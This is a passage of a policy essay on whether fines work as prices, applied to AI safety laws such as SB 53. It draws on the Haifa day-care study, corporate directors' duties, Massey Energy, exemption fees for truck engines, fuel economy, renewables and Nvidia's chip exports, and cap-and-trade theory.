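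Gneezy and Rustichini model this as a simple game. The day-care owner is equally likely to be severe or mild, and parents cannot tell which. A severe owner can expel a child, while a mild one can only charge a fine. Either type loses something by acting, so she tolerates a little lateness. Parents come late as often as either type will tolerate, but no more, because the owner might be severe.

Suppose that coming late one afternoon is worth 20 shekels to a parent, and that having to find a new day-care centre would cost 5,000. If the parent oversteps the limit on lateness, there is a 50% chance of losing the 5,000 and a 50% chance of a 10-shekel fine. The expected loss is 2,505 shekels, so overstepping the limit isn't worth it for 20. But if the owner responds to lateness with a fine, the parent concludes that the owner is mild and will only impose fines. Each late afternoon is then worth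 20 shekels and costs 10, so the parent comes late whenever it is useful. Cancelling the fine doesn't change this, because the parent still believes that the owner is mild.

This explanation accounts for all three stages of the experiment without extra assumptions. It also fits the gradual rise in the early weeks, when parents may have been testing whether anything worse than the fine would follow. Still, Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that they could not rule out either explanation with their data.

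"A Fine Is a Price" also considers the possibility that parents' lateness depends on whether other parents are late. If one parent is already late, the teacher has to stay anyway, so a second late parent barely inconveniences her. Parents at a centre might therefore settle into a habit of either punctuality or lateness, and the fine may have moved six centres from the first to the second. Something similar could happen among AI developers, since a company may see little point in delaying a model for safety tests if its competitors have already released comparable models without them.

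### What developers learn from a maximum fine

Before SB 53, AI developers were in much the same position as the parents. Several had voluntarily published safety frameworks, but nobody knew what officials would do to a company that ignored its own. The California law now sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

Take the developer that could gain $40 million by releasing a model six weeks early. Suppose its managers had thought there was a 2% chance that breaking a public safety promise would provoke a drastic response, such as a long ban on the model, at a cost of $2 billion. The expected cost of that risk is $40 million, which cancels the gain. If the managers take the $1 million maximum as a sign that nothing worse will happen, the expected cost falls to at most $1 million, and the law would have made early release more attractive.

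Managers could easily be wrong to treat the fines in SB 53 as permission. A legislature can pass a harsher law after a scandal, and people harmed by a model may still be able to sue. SB 53 also requires developers to report serious incidents, which makes officials more likely to learn of a breach. Whether the law has weakened or strengthened deterrence depends on how worried managers were before it passed, and nobody seems to have measured that.

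In the model, parents come late more often only because being late is worth more to them than the fine. This suggests that a published maximum fine does no damage if it exceeds what a firm gains by breaking the rule, since a firm that believes it will pay that much has no reason to break it. The EU's ceiling of 3% of turnover is therefore much less likely to backfire than a flat $1 million.

A legislature can also make clear that a fine is not the worst possible penalty. New York and Illinois raise their maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations, but this only gives developers a second price, which is still low. The FRONTIER Act's emergency suspensions and criminal penalties would expose developers to more than fines.

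If the fine instead displaces a moral motive, these measures may not be enough. Officials would also have to make clear that a company that pays has still done wrong, for example by publishing a finding against it or requiring it to admit the breach. Repealing a fine that had backfired would not help much under either explanation. At the day-care centres, lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, for as long as the researchers tracked it.

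### Later evidence

In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the experiment at ten centres over 18 weeks, again using a fine of 10 shekels at six of them, and this time recorded each family's lateness. Late arrivals again rose when the fine began, and rose further when it ended. The second increase was statistically significant, unlike in the original study. The families who had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness the most.

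The centres in the second study belonged to an organisation that advised managers to charge either nothing or 10 shekels. Parents who knew this had good reason to think that 10 shekels was the most they would pay, which fits the idea that they learned from the fine what the worst outcome was. But the second study adds less evidence than an independent replication would, because the same researchers ran both studies in the same country with the same fine, and the 2005 paper only briefly summarises the results.

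Later survey experiments, however, suggest that people do not treat a fine as permission. Researchers asked people online to imagine being parents at a day-care centre and, in a separate study, filling in a tax return. Introducing a fine led respondents to say they would break the rules less, and they expected other people to do the same. The studies found very little sign that the fine displaced moral motives. When the fine ended, respondents went back to their original answers.

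These results weaken the case that fines generally backfire, but they do not show that the Haifa result was a fluke. People may say in a survey that a fine would deter them, then behave differently on a busy afternoon. And if parents in Haifa learned by arriving late over several weeks and seeing what happened, a short survey would probably miss that effect.

Drivers respond to fines much as Becker would have predicted. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine went up or when they were more likely to be caught. Those with criminal records ran more red lights on average than others, but responded just as strongly to a higher fine. Drivers already knew that running a red light was illegal and carried a fine, so raising the fine did not turn a favour into a purchase or suggest that the authorities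 were lenient.

In a 2005 study of water pollution by American pulp and paper mills, the economists Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that when a regulator fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds in the following year. Most of the effect came from other mills, which seem to have concluded that the regulator was tougher than they had thought.

Those managers may have learned from a fine that the mills' regulator was serious, much as the parents in Haifa may have learned that the owner was mild. If so, the first penalty under SB 53 could matter well beyond the company that pays it. If California takes years to collect a small sum for a serious breach, other developers will learn that they have little to fear. A prompt penalty at the maximum, followed by close attention to whether the company changes its conduct, would suggest the opposite.

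### From parents to companies

A parent who picks up a child late makes the decision, pays the fine and faces the teacher. In a large company, an executive usually decides to release the model while the shareholders bear the fine, and neither the executive nor the shareholders may ever meet anyone the model harms. *Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking*, a 2026 essay by the law professor William Moon, cites research suggesting that people in organisations feel less responsible for misconduct than they would on their own. If so, a fine may have less moral motivation to displace in a company than in a parent. But employees still have consciences, and a safety researcher who objects to an early release will find it harder to persuade colleagues who see the fine as just another launch cost.

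Companies can also learn about penalties faster than parents, because a developer's lawyers can read the maximum penalty on the day a bill is published instead of learning it through weeks of trial and error. The lawyers can find out what other powers officials have, so they are less likely than a parent to assume that a small fine is the only consequence. The effect of a fine on a company therefore probably depends less on whether it exists than on how large it is and what else could follow.

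Companies do treat some fines as prices. Palmiter (2011), in *Duty of Obedience*, gives the example of a delivery firm that double-parks its vans because prompt service is worth more to it than the parking fines. He thinks such calculations are unavoidable in a heavily regulated economy and that courts should often leave them alone. But he would treat a company differently if it persisted in illegal conduct despite a clear and compelling legal command.

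Many AI safety duties are hard to place on either side of that line. A developer defies a clear command if it deliberately skips an assessment that its framework plainly requires and then releases the model. But when OpenAI was accused of failing to publish the risk tiers described in its framework, it replied that it had complied with the law. If a duty is vague enough for a company to dispute in good faith, the company's managers can take a legal risk without deciding to break the law.

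### May directors choose to pay?

In 1982 Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, leading scholars of law and economics, wrote that managers "not only may but also should" break rules when doing so is profitable. They were writing about economic regulation and excluded violence and other acts that are wrong in themselves. They reasoned that the penalty shows how much the legislature wants firms to give up to comply. If obeying a rule costs a company $40 million and the penalty is $1 million, then on this view the legislature did not want the company to spend the $40 million.

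The fines in AI laws probably don't reflect how much lawmakers think compliance is worth. New York's lawmakers cut their maximum fines by about 90% to bring them closer to California's, not because they had decided that safety frameworks were less valuable. Treating a fine as the value of compliance also ignores the chance that a violator will escape punishment.

Bubb and Cohen (2026), in *Splitting Caremark's Atom*, also object that a company that treats a sanction as a price is relying on the number the state was least able to work out. Their objection recalls Cooter's advice to use sanctions where the harm is hard to measure.

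Corporate law has kept most large American companies from following Easterbrook and Fischel's advice. About half of those listed on the stock market are incorporated in Delaware, whose law governs their directors' duties wherever the company does business. Delaware allows corporations to pursue only lawful business by lawful acts. Directors who knowingly have the company break the law breach their duty of loyalty to it, even if the company profits. Raz, in *The Legal Primacy Norm* (2022), points out that shareholders cannot authorise lawbreaking either, however large their majority.

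The idea is older than Delaware's modern case law. In 1909 a New York court held the directors of an amusement park personally liable for hush money the company had paid so it could open illegally on Sundays. The court did not excuse them even though paying may well have been good business.

Directors of Delaware companies also have a duty of oversight, often called the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 case. They must try in good faith to set up a system that alerts them when the company may be breaking the law, and they must pay attention to its reports. If they fail, shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf. A company can normally protect its directors from paying damages for careless mistakes, but not for knowing violations of the law.

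Shareholders can enforce the oversight duty only by showing that directors acted in bad faith, which means roughly that they knew they were neglecting their duty. According to Bubb and Cohen, courts also look at whether the legal risk was "mission critical" to the business. They argue that this encourages boards to treat other penalties as a cost of doing business and to comply only when it is profitable. If a company sells little besides AI, a court might well regard the safety of its main model as mission critical, but it would be much less likely to say so of a late form listing the company's owners and addresses.

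### Massey Energy

The coal company Massey Energy shows how little these duties may achieve when managers regard violations as routine. *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* (Strine, 2011), a Delaware Court of Chancery ruling, sets out the company's record. Massey was the sixth-largest coal producer in the United States, and its chief executive, Don Blankenship, thought he knew more about mine safety than the government did. In 2005 he told mine superintendents to ignore any instruction to do something other than "run coal", such as building overcasts, which are part of a mine's ventilation system. A week later he wrote again to say he had not meant to put profit before safety.

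In 2006 a fire at one of Massey's mines killed two men. The company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2008, including a felony count of wilfully violating safety standards, and agreed to pay $4.5 million. It paid another $20 million that year to settle claims that it had broken its water pollution permits 4,500 times. It also set up a board committee to settle a lawsuit by shareholders, and the committee had to report to the full board on safety every quarter.

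Safety citations rose every year from 2005 to 2009. In 2009, federal inspectors issued 10,653 citations and orders, and Massey contested about a third of its alleged violations, more than any other coal company. A mine could delay being classed as a repeat offender by contesting serious citations. That status made it easier for inspectors to order miners out.

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. An investigation for the state's governor found that the company had failed to ventilate the mine properly, to spread enough crushed limestone to stop coal dust igniting, and to maintain the water sprays that put out small fires. Inspectors had cited the mine for ventilation failures in every month of 2009. After the disaster, Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, described the company's history of violations as "a normal part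 of the mining process".

Shareholders sued Massey's directors, alleging that regulators had assessed the company nearly $27 million for safety violations since May 2008, less than 1% of its stock market value of about $3.5 billion. The directors replied that inspectors had become stricter across the industry and that Massey's violations per day of inspection were close to average. Both claims could be true, since a company may receive an average number of citations in an industry where many firms put up with them and still run a very dangerous mine.

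It is less clear that Massey had calculated that breaking the rules would be profitable. As Strine noted, a manager who cared only about profit would hardly want to destroy a productive mine. Massey recorded a $166.6 million charge for the disaster, and the shareholders' expert estimated the total loss at $900 million to $1.4 billion. Managers who compare the cost of complying only with the fine leave out the cost of the accident that the rule is supposed to prevent. An AI developer could make the same mistake, and the $1 million fine would not help it avoid doing so, because the amount is almost no guide to what a serious accident would cost the company.

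The lawsuit reached Strine because a rival, Alpha Natural Resources, had agreed to buy Massey, and the shareholders wanted him to block the merger. He refused, but he wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers" and that the claims against the directors would probably have survived a motion to dismiss. Winning at trial would have been much harder because the shareholders would have had to prove what each director knew. Even if they won, the directors might not have been able to pay a large judgment.

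The merger went through, and the case never reached trial. The Delaware Court of Chancery ended it in 2017 with *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation*, because investors who give up their shares in a merger lose the right to sue on the company's behalf. By then, a federal jury had convicted Blankenship of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, and he spent a year in prison. The company could not pay to avoid this punishment, but it came years after the deaths.

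### Moving to a more lenient state

Suppose the board of a Delaware AI company records in its minutes that it will release a model without the required assessment and pay the $1 million fine. The directors have breached their duty, even though the company came out $39 million ahead. But any damages they pay go to the company, which has lost very little. Bubb and Cohen want courts to count everything that enforcement cost the company, without subtracting its gains from breaking the law. Even then, the directors would owe only about $1 million plus legal costs. A low maximum fine therefore limits the directors' risk as well as the company's, unless the breach leads to a disaster.

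Moon thinks that directors are unlikely to pay out of their own pockets, but that a lawsuit can damage their reputations, especially if it exposes internal documents. Delaware lets shareholders inspect a company's records if they can show a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing. Shareholders obtained more than 630,000 pages of records before suing Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX crashes.

Companies can avoid much of this by incorporating elsewhere, without moving their offices or staff. Moon examines Nevada and the Cayman Islands, which he calls havens for corporate lawbreaking. Both forbid directors to break the law intentionally, but they make it hard to prove that a violation was intentional, and neither lets shareholders sue directors for failing to watch for violations. In Nevada, shareholders generally need to own at least 15% of a private company to inspect its records, and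 listed companies can refuse inspection. In the Cayman Islands, a company can rule out inspection, and shareholders need a court's permission to sue on its behalf.

Moon's evidence is about what the law allows. He does not show that companies break more rules after they move, and firms have other reasons for leaving Delaware, including disputes over executive pay. Laws such as SB 53 also apply to a developer wherever it is incorporated. A company that moves escapes only pressure from its own shareholders, who often gain from profitable lawbreaking and may not want to sue anyway. Moon suggests that prosecutors make up for the lost pressure by looking more closely at companies incorporated in lenient places.

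The leading AI developers have incorporated in different states. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside profit, as Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes. OpenAI's main business has had the same form since its restructuring in 2025, and Google's parent, Alphabet, was also set up in Delaware. Elon Musk incorporated his AI company, xAI, in Nevada in 2023, and moved Twitter there from Delaware the same year and the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2024. SpaceX, which took over xAI in 2026, left Delaware for Texas in 2024. Since 2025 Texas has allowed listed companies to require shareholders to own a minimum stake, set as high as 3% of shares, before suing on the company's behalf. At a company as valuable as SpaceX, a 3% minimum would exclude almost everyone.

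## Fees that buy an exemption

A company that pays an exemption fee stays within the law, so its directors don't breach their duties by choosing to pay. The fee also doesn't have to be adjusted for the chance that the company escapes detection, because nobody has to catch the company before it pays.

Suppose a firm saves $30 million a year by not meeting a standard. If the fee stays at $20 million a year, the firm will pay it indefinitely and keep the other $10 million. If the fee starts at $20 million and rises by $10 million a year, paying is profitable in the first year, breaks even in the second and loses money from the third, so the firm can buy about two years of delay but not a permanent exemption. The effects of a fee also depend on who may pay it, how far below the standard they may fall, and who receives the money.

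### Diesel engines that miss the standard

Since 1977, the US Clean Air Act has let makers of heavy truck engines pay a fee instead of meeting an emission standard. Although the fee is called a nonconformance penalty, a manufacturer that pays it receives the same certificate to sell its engines as one that meets the standard. EPA's *Nonconformance Penalties for On-Highway Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines* (2012) explains that Congress created the fee because the act lets the agency set standards that no existing technology can meet, and a manufacturer that failed to develop the technology in time would have to leave the market. Without the fee, the agency might have set weaker standards for everyone to keep the slowest firm in business.

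The agency may offer the fee only if a standard has become harder to meet, meeting it takes substantial work, and at least one manufacturer is likely to miss the deadline for technological rather than financial reasons. Once the agency offers the fee for a class of engine, any manufacturer of that class may use the option. The manufacturer must test engines from its production line, and the fee depends on the result. Engines above a fixed upper limit cannot be sold, even if the manufacturer pays. The tested level also becomes the engine's legal standard, so the manufacturer may have to recall engines that later exceed it.

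Congress required the fee to rise over time and with the amount of excess pollution, and to remove any competitive disadvantage for firms that comply. EPA therefore bases the fee on what a manufacturer with unusually high compliance costs, and its customers, would save if it didn't comply, not on the harm to people who breathe the exhaust. EPA's *Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027 and Later Heavy-Duty Highway* (2026) proposes a maximum fee of $6,781 for the largest engines, including $2,041 for the extra cost of the fluid that a cleaner engine consumes over its life. If the fee left that out, truck buyers would have a reason to prefer the dirtier engine.

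### Navistar and its competitors

In 2001 the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered a 95% cut in nitrogen oxides from heavy diesel engines by 2010. Most manufacturers spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a system that treats the exhaust with a chemical, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Mack Trucks, Inc. v. EPA* (2012). Navistar instead tried to reduce the pollution inside the engine by recirculating exhaust gas, but its engines never met the standard. It kept selling them by using emission credits saved from earlier years. In October 2011 it told the EPA that the credits would run out in 2012.

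In January 2012 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued an interim rule, without first asking for public comment, that let Navistar sell engines that exceeded the nitrogen oxide standard if it paid a penalty of up to $1,919 per engine. The engines could emit 0.50 grams per horsepower-hour, two and a half times the standard of 0.20. DieselNet reported that Navistar recorded a $10 million charge for the penalties in a single quarter. Navistar's competitors sued, complaining that the penalty was less than the cost of the equipment they had installed to comply.

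The court struck down the interim rule in June 2012 because the agency had no good reason to skip public comment. Truckinginfo quotes the judges as finding no real emergency except the one "facing Navistar's bottom line". They did not decide whether the fee was too low, but the agency's final rule in September set the maximum at $3,775, about twice the earlier figure, mainly because of new information about fuel and exhaust fluid prices. By the agency's revised estimate, Navistar had been paying about half of what it would take to put its competitors on equal terms.

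The final fee rose with the engine's emissions. For an engine emitting 0.30 grams, a third of the way from the standard to the upper limit, the fee was $1,259, a third of the maximum. The agency expected the maximum to exceed $5,000 by 2015, which it thought would make paying the fee impractical for any manufacturer.

Competitors challenged this rule too, and won again in the D.C. Circuit's *Daimler Trucks North America LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013). The agency had never before proposed the fee after a standard took effect. Under its regulations, the fee depended on whether substantial work "will be required" to meet the standard, and by 2012 most manufacturers had already done that work. The agency changed the wording so that past work counted, but hadn't given notice that it might do so. Its lawyer told the court that cancelling the rule would do no harm, because Navistar's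 circumstances had changed.

Navistar had announced in July 2012 that it would adopt its competitors' technology, with engines due early the next year. The fee worked as Congress intended in that a laggard stayed in business long enough to catch up. It is hard to know how much the rising fee contributed to the switch, since Navistar's own approach had failed and its credits were gone. Competitors that had invested on time still faced an underpriced rival for months, and their two court victories could not undo its sales.

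### The proposal for 2027

In July 2026 EPA proposed to offer the fee again, for engines that miss a new standard of 35 milligrams per horsepower-hour. EPA's *Proposed Rule* (2026) describes the fee as a way to help manufacturers that need more time and to prevent supply disruptions. According to the dealer Rush Truck Centers, the upper limit would be 200 milligrams, the old standard. A manufacturer that paid the fee could therefore keep selling an engine that emits almost six times the new limit.

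Under the agency's existing formula, the fee for a large engine would rise by about $90 for each milligram above the standard until emissions reached about 104 milligrams. At that point the fee would be $6,202, the average manufacturer's cost of complying. If emissions nearly doubled from there, to 200 milligrams, the fee would rise by only $579, or about $6 a milligram. It would rise more slowly because it is based on the cost of complying, and most of that cost comes from adding the new equipment at all. But this gives a manufacturer that has decided to pay little reason to get close to the standard.

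The refund for complying later is also small. A manufacturer that replaces the engine with a compliant one can recover up to 90% of the part of the fee that represents engineering work. For the largest engines that part is $167, so the refund is at most about $150 of the $6,781 fee.

It is unclear which manufacturer would be the laggard this time. The EPA analysis lists five that have announced engines emitting 50 milligrams or less, including International (formerly Navistar). According to the law firm Van Ness Feldman, the agency itself believes that most manufacturers have already planned engines that meet the 2027 standards. In comments on the wider proposal, which would also shorten emissions warranties, a group of states and cities led by the California Attorney General (2026) argued that it would increase pollution and that the agency had not evaluated the consequences. The final rule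 was still pending in mid-November, six weeks before the 2027 standards were due to apply, according to Clark's (2026) *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes*.

An offer this late does harm even if few firms accept it. Manufacturers that expect another before every hard deadline have less reason to invest early, and those that did invest early have learned that their competitors may not need to make the same investment.

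### Carmakers that paid for years

US fuel-economy penalties were meant as sanctions, but for carmakers willing to pay, they worked as exemption fees. Under a 1975 law, a carmaker whose fleet fell short of the standard had acted unlawfully and owed a civil penalty. But the penalty followed a fixed formula with a published rate, and the regulator could not block sales of the cars. A company could therefore fall short by any amount, for any number of years, as long as it paid.

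The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker* explains that carmakers owed a penalty for each tenth of a mile per gallon by which they fell short, and that some chose to pay because less efficient vehicles were so profitable. At $14 per tenth, the rate for 2019 models, a fleet that fell short by two miles per gallon owed $280 per vehicle, or about half a per cent of the price of a $50,000 pickup truck.

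For most of the law's history, the rate was even lower. It was $5 when the standards first applied to 1978 models and only $5.50 forty years later, when it would have needed to be about $19 to keep up with inflation. During those decades, European luxury carmakers treated the charge as a price and routinely paid it, while American manufacturers treated it as a sanction and generally complied. The American companies said one reason was the risk that shareholders would sue over a deliberate violation.

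The American companies eventually paid too. General Motors paid $128.2 million, which Just Auto links to the company's 2016 and 2017 models. Stellantis, which owns Chrysler and Jeep, paid nearly $400 million for 2016 to 2019 and another $190.7 million for 2019 and 2020, according to CarSifu's *US tells automakers they face no fuel economy penalties*.

In July 2025 Congress cut the maximum penalty for missing fuel economy standards to zero. The standards remain in the statute, according to Sidley's *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties for Passenger Cars*. The regulator then told carmakers that the change would apply from the 2022 model year, for which it had not yet assessed penalties. Ford, General Motors and Stellantis were likely to gain most, according to The Detroit News' *Trump regulators to zero out fuel economy fines dating to 2022* (2025).

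A company that had spent money to make its 2022 models comply got nothing back, while one that had planned to pay the fee no longer owed it. Carmakers choose engines years before they sell the cars, so the fee they expect to owe later influences their designs. If managers think there is an even chance that Congress will abolish a $280 charge, it influences them about as much as a $140 charge would.

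### A cap on the cost of renewable electricity

Lawmakers may also want some firms to pay instead of complying if compliance becomes too expensive. Many US states require electricity suppliers to obtain a rising share of their power from renewable sources and to prove it with certificates, one for each megawatt-hour generated. In several of these states, a supplier without enough certificates can make an "alternative compliance payment" for each one it lacks.

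A supplier that sells a million megawatt-hours a year and must cover 20% of them needs 200,000 certificates. If the payment is $40 per missing certificate and certificates cost $35, the supplier buys them for $7 million. If a shortage pushes certificates to $60, it pays the state $8 million instead of spending $12 million. The mandate therefore cannot cost this supplier more than $8 million a year, or 0.8 cents for each kilowatt-hour it sells. Certificates will rarely trade above $40, since no supplier needs to pay more. Price ceilings in permit markets work similarly.

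The payment has no technological test and no final year, and any supplier may use it for its whole obligation. Some states have also lowered the fee. Massachusetts cut its payment for new renewable sources from just over $70 in 2020 to $40 in 2023. That protects customers, but it also lowers the most a wind or solar developer can earn from a certificate, and projects that need more will not be built.

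Massachusetts spends the fees on developing renewable energy, so a supplier that pays still contributes something to the mandate's purpose. The size of that contribution depends on what the state buys and how soon. The arrangement is easy to defend when progress toward the goal accumulates over many years. If suppliers fall 5% short one year, the state can make up the missing megawatt-hours later, and the delay doesn't cause a disaster.

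### A share of chip sales to China

The closest case in AI concerns the chips that train and run the models. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China because they could strengthen China's armed forces and its AI developers. In April 2025 the government began to require a licence for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall within earlier limits. In August, President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would receive licences and pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's MI308 in China. Trump said he had asked for 20%.

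No statute or regulation set the fee. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials had said they expected 15% or more of the revenue, but that the government had published no rule requiring it. There were also no published criteria for who could pay, no schedule of increases and no end date.

Critics in both parties objected that the government was putting national security up for sale. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, warned against a precedent that gives the government an incentive to grant licences. Taking 15% of the revenue did not make the chips any safer to export, and if they were already safe, the companies should not have needed to pay. Nvidia's profit margins were large enough for it to absorb much of the charge, which limited how far the fee could reduce the danger by discouraging sales.

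The administration replied that the danger was small. Trump called the H20 obsolete, and officials argued that selling older chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deny revenue to Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. This is a reasonable argument for granting the licences, though experts disagree about it, but it does not explain the 15% charge. Trump essentially argued that the country deserved a share of the revenue in return for granting a valuable permission, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that other industries might follow the same model.

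The legal objection rests partly on the US Constitution, which says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". The government may charge exporters for services, but in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo rather than on use of the port. A fee set as a percentage of revenue has the same defect. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also forbids fees for applying for an export licence or having the application considered. The government's best defence was probably that the money was not a tax because the companies had agreed to pay it, but a payment is hardly voluntary if a firm cannot get its licence without it.

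No court was likely to rule on the chip payments soon. Nvidia and AMD were the obvious parties to challenge them, but both wanted the licences. Someone who feared that the chips would make the world more dangerous would have struggled to show a court any personal injury. Navistar's competitors, by contrast, could sue over the truck-engine fee because Congress had written it partly to protect them.

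In December 2025 Trump extended the approach to the H200, which the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated to be almost six times as powerful as the H20. The government's share rose to 25%, and this time the administration gave the charge a legal form. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider H200 exports case by case, provided that an independent American laboratory tested the chips and that shipments to China stayed below half of the volume sold to American customers. Trump then imposed a 25% import tariff on chips of this kind, with exemptions for those staying in the country for uses such as American data centres. The chips are made in Taiwan, so those bound for China incur the tariff when they enter the United States for testing.

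A tariff on imports falls outside the wording of the ban on export taxes. But a court might still ask whether a charge on goods imported only to be re-exported is in substance an export tax, much as the Supreme Court looked past the word "penalty" in the health insurance case.

The arrangement raised very little money at first. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth between August and October 2025. A 15% share of that would be about $7.5 million. In February 2026, Nvidia reported that it had licences for small quantities of the H200 but had not yet earned revenue from them.

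| Scheme | Charge | Change over time | Limit on what paying allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck engines, 2012 | Up to $3,775 per engine | Rises each year | 2.5 times the standard |
| Fuel economy | $14 per tenth of a mile per gallon, per vehicle (2019 models) | Zero for 2022 models onwards | None |
| Renewable electricity, Massachusetts | $40 per megawatt-hour | Fell from just over $70 | None |
| AI chips to China | 15% of revenue, then a 25% tariff | Rose as the government allowed a stronger chip | Chip performance and, from 2026, volume |

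### Buying time or buying the protection

Navistar paid because it could not yet build a compliant engine, and the rising charge gave it a reason to finish one. Nvidia's fee gave it no such reason, because no further engineering would have ended the fee, and a year of payments does not make an H200 safer to export. The engine fee was meant to cancel the benefit of the permission by taking back whatever the manufacturer had saved by not complying. In Nvidia's case, the government raised its percentage when it allowed a stronger chip, so the charge rose with the value of the permission.

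The harms also differ. Each extra truck adds a little pollution, and regulators can estimate the total before they offer the fee, knowing that no engine will exceed the upper limit. A shipment of chips may do no harm for years and then contribute to an important weapon or model, and the government cannot recall it. The performance and volume limits in the January 2026 rules are meant to work somewhat like an upper limit, and they probably do more for security than the 25% charge does.

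A fee that buys time also depends on officials being able to measure the shortfall. They can test an engine and find that it emits 0.30 grams instead of the permitted 0.20, but nobody can put a similar number on a developer that has finished two-thirds of its risk assessment, because the missing third might contain the one test that would have revealed a serious danger. Officials could still charge the developer for each week of delay, but they could not promise that its model was only slightly less safe than the standard requires.

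### When the seller needs the money

A government that earns money from exemptions has a reason to keep granting them. In Maryland, for example, electricity suppliers must buy renewable energy certificates or pay the state a fee. The state let the fee for most renewable power fall from $30 in 2023 to $25 in 2025. Certificates in the regional market often cost more than that, so suppliers increasingly paid the fee. The payments built up in a state energy fund, and in 2025 the legislature used about $200 million from it for popular refunds on household electricity bills. There would have been much less to refund if suppliers had bought enough certificates.

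The tobacco settlement of 1998 created a stronger dependence. The largest American cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states every year, in amounts that depend on how many cigarettes they sell. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about light cigarettes, and to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal. The company warned that posting the bond might cause it to miss a payment of about $2.6 billion to the states. Attorneys general from many of the states that had sued the industry asked the court to accept a smaller bond, and the judge reduced it.

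Income can affect how officials enforce ordinary rules as well. The economists Thomas Garrett and Gary Wagner found in 2009 that police in North Carolina counties issued more traffic tickets in the year after local revenue fell, but did not issue correspondingly fewer after it rose. Stricter enforcement brought those officials more income, but an official who sells exemptions earns more by enforcing the rule less.

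If chip sales to China reached $20 billion a year, a 25% charge would raise up to $5 billion, more than 20 times the yearly budget of the Commerce Department bureau that licenses the exports. An official who wanted to refuse a licence because of new intelligence about a buyer would then have to justify the lost income as well as the lost sale. But the charge would also give the government a financial reason to stop smuggling, since it collects nothing on smuggled chips.

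Small sums create no such pressure. Fuel-economy penalties brought in a few hundred million dollars in a good year, a trivial amount in the federal budget, and Congress gave up the revenue without having to replace it. The government never came to depend on revenue from inefficient cars, but Treasury officials also had little reason to defend the penalty when carmakers wanted it gone.

Legislators can reduce the temptation to sell exemptions by sending the money to someone other than the officials who grant them. Truck manufacturers pay the federal government rather than the EPA, so the officials who decide whether to offer the fee raise no money for their own programmes. This works less well for the chip payments, because the president who negotiated the percentage also controls the licensing and answers to voters for the budget.

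## Tradable permits

With tradable permits, the government limits the total amount of an activity, such as pollution, and firms settle the price of permits among themselves. A firm can buy permits to avoid making its own cuts, but the total allowed stays the same because the firm that sold them must pollute less. If the government instead sells exemptions for a fee, it sets the price but cannot be sure how many firms will pay.

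### How cap and trade works

Economists call the usual arrangement cap and trade. Officials set a cap, the most that all the covered firms together may emit in a year, and normally lower it over time. They divide the cap into permits, often called allowances, each covering one tonne of emissions. Then they auction the permits or give them away, either in proportion to each firm's past emissions or according to its output.

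During the year, firms measure their emissions, and officials or independent verifiers check the figures. Firms that need more permits buy them from firms with permits to spare. After the year ends, each firm surrenders one permit for every tonne it emitted, and a firm that is short pays a penalty. The European Union's *Directive 2003/87/EC* (2003) makes monitoring, reporting and surrendering permits conditions of the licence that each factory or power station needs before it can emit.

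Suppose two factories each emit 100 tonnes a year, and their combined emissions are capped at 140, so they must cut 60 tonnes between them. Factory A can cut its emissions for $20 a tonne, while factory B has older equipment and would have to spend $80. If officials order each to cut 30 tonnes, A spends $600 and B spends $2,400, for a total of $3,000.

Now suppose officials give each factory 70 permits, and permits trade at $50. Factory A cuts 60 tonnes for $1,200 and sells its 30 spare permits for $1,500. Factory B buys them and cuts nothing. Emissions are still 140 tonnes, but the cuts cost $1,200 instead of $3,000. Factory A ends up $300 ahead, factory B saves $900, and officials don't have to find out which factory can cut more cheaply. Trading saves money only because the factories' costs differ, so it would save nothing if both could cut for $50 a tonne.

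### Fixing the price or fixing the total

If officials knew every firm's costs, they could set a fee at which firms would choose to emit exactly as much as a cap would allow. In practice they have to guess those costs, and Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) works out whether a fee or a cap does better when the guess is wrong. If cutting emissions turns out to be more expensive than officials expected, firms cut less than intended under a fee, but under a cap they make the full cut whatever it costs.

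Weitzman's formula gives the advantage of a price over a quantity, in money:

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

C″ is the rate at which the cost of cutting one more tonne rises as firms cut more. B″ is the rate at which the benefit of cutting one more tonne changes, and it is negative because the first cuts usually do the most good. σ² measures how badly officials may misjudge the cost of cutting one more tonne (it is the variance of their error). A price is better if Δ is positive, and a fixed quantity is better if it is negative. The sign depends only on whether the cost or the benefit of cutting one more tonne changes faster.

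Suppose the cost of cutting one more tonne rises by $2 with each tonne cut, and officials typically misjudge it by $10, so σ² is 100. If they set a price, firms will cut about 5 tonnes more or less than planned. Compared with a fixed quantity, this saves $25 on average, because firms cut less when cutting is expensive and more when it is cheap. But missing the target also costs the public. If the benefit of cutting one more tonne falls by $1 with each tonne cut, the public loses $12.50 on average, so the price is better by $12.50. If the benefit falls by $10 with each tonne, the public loses $125, and the fixed quantity is better by $100.

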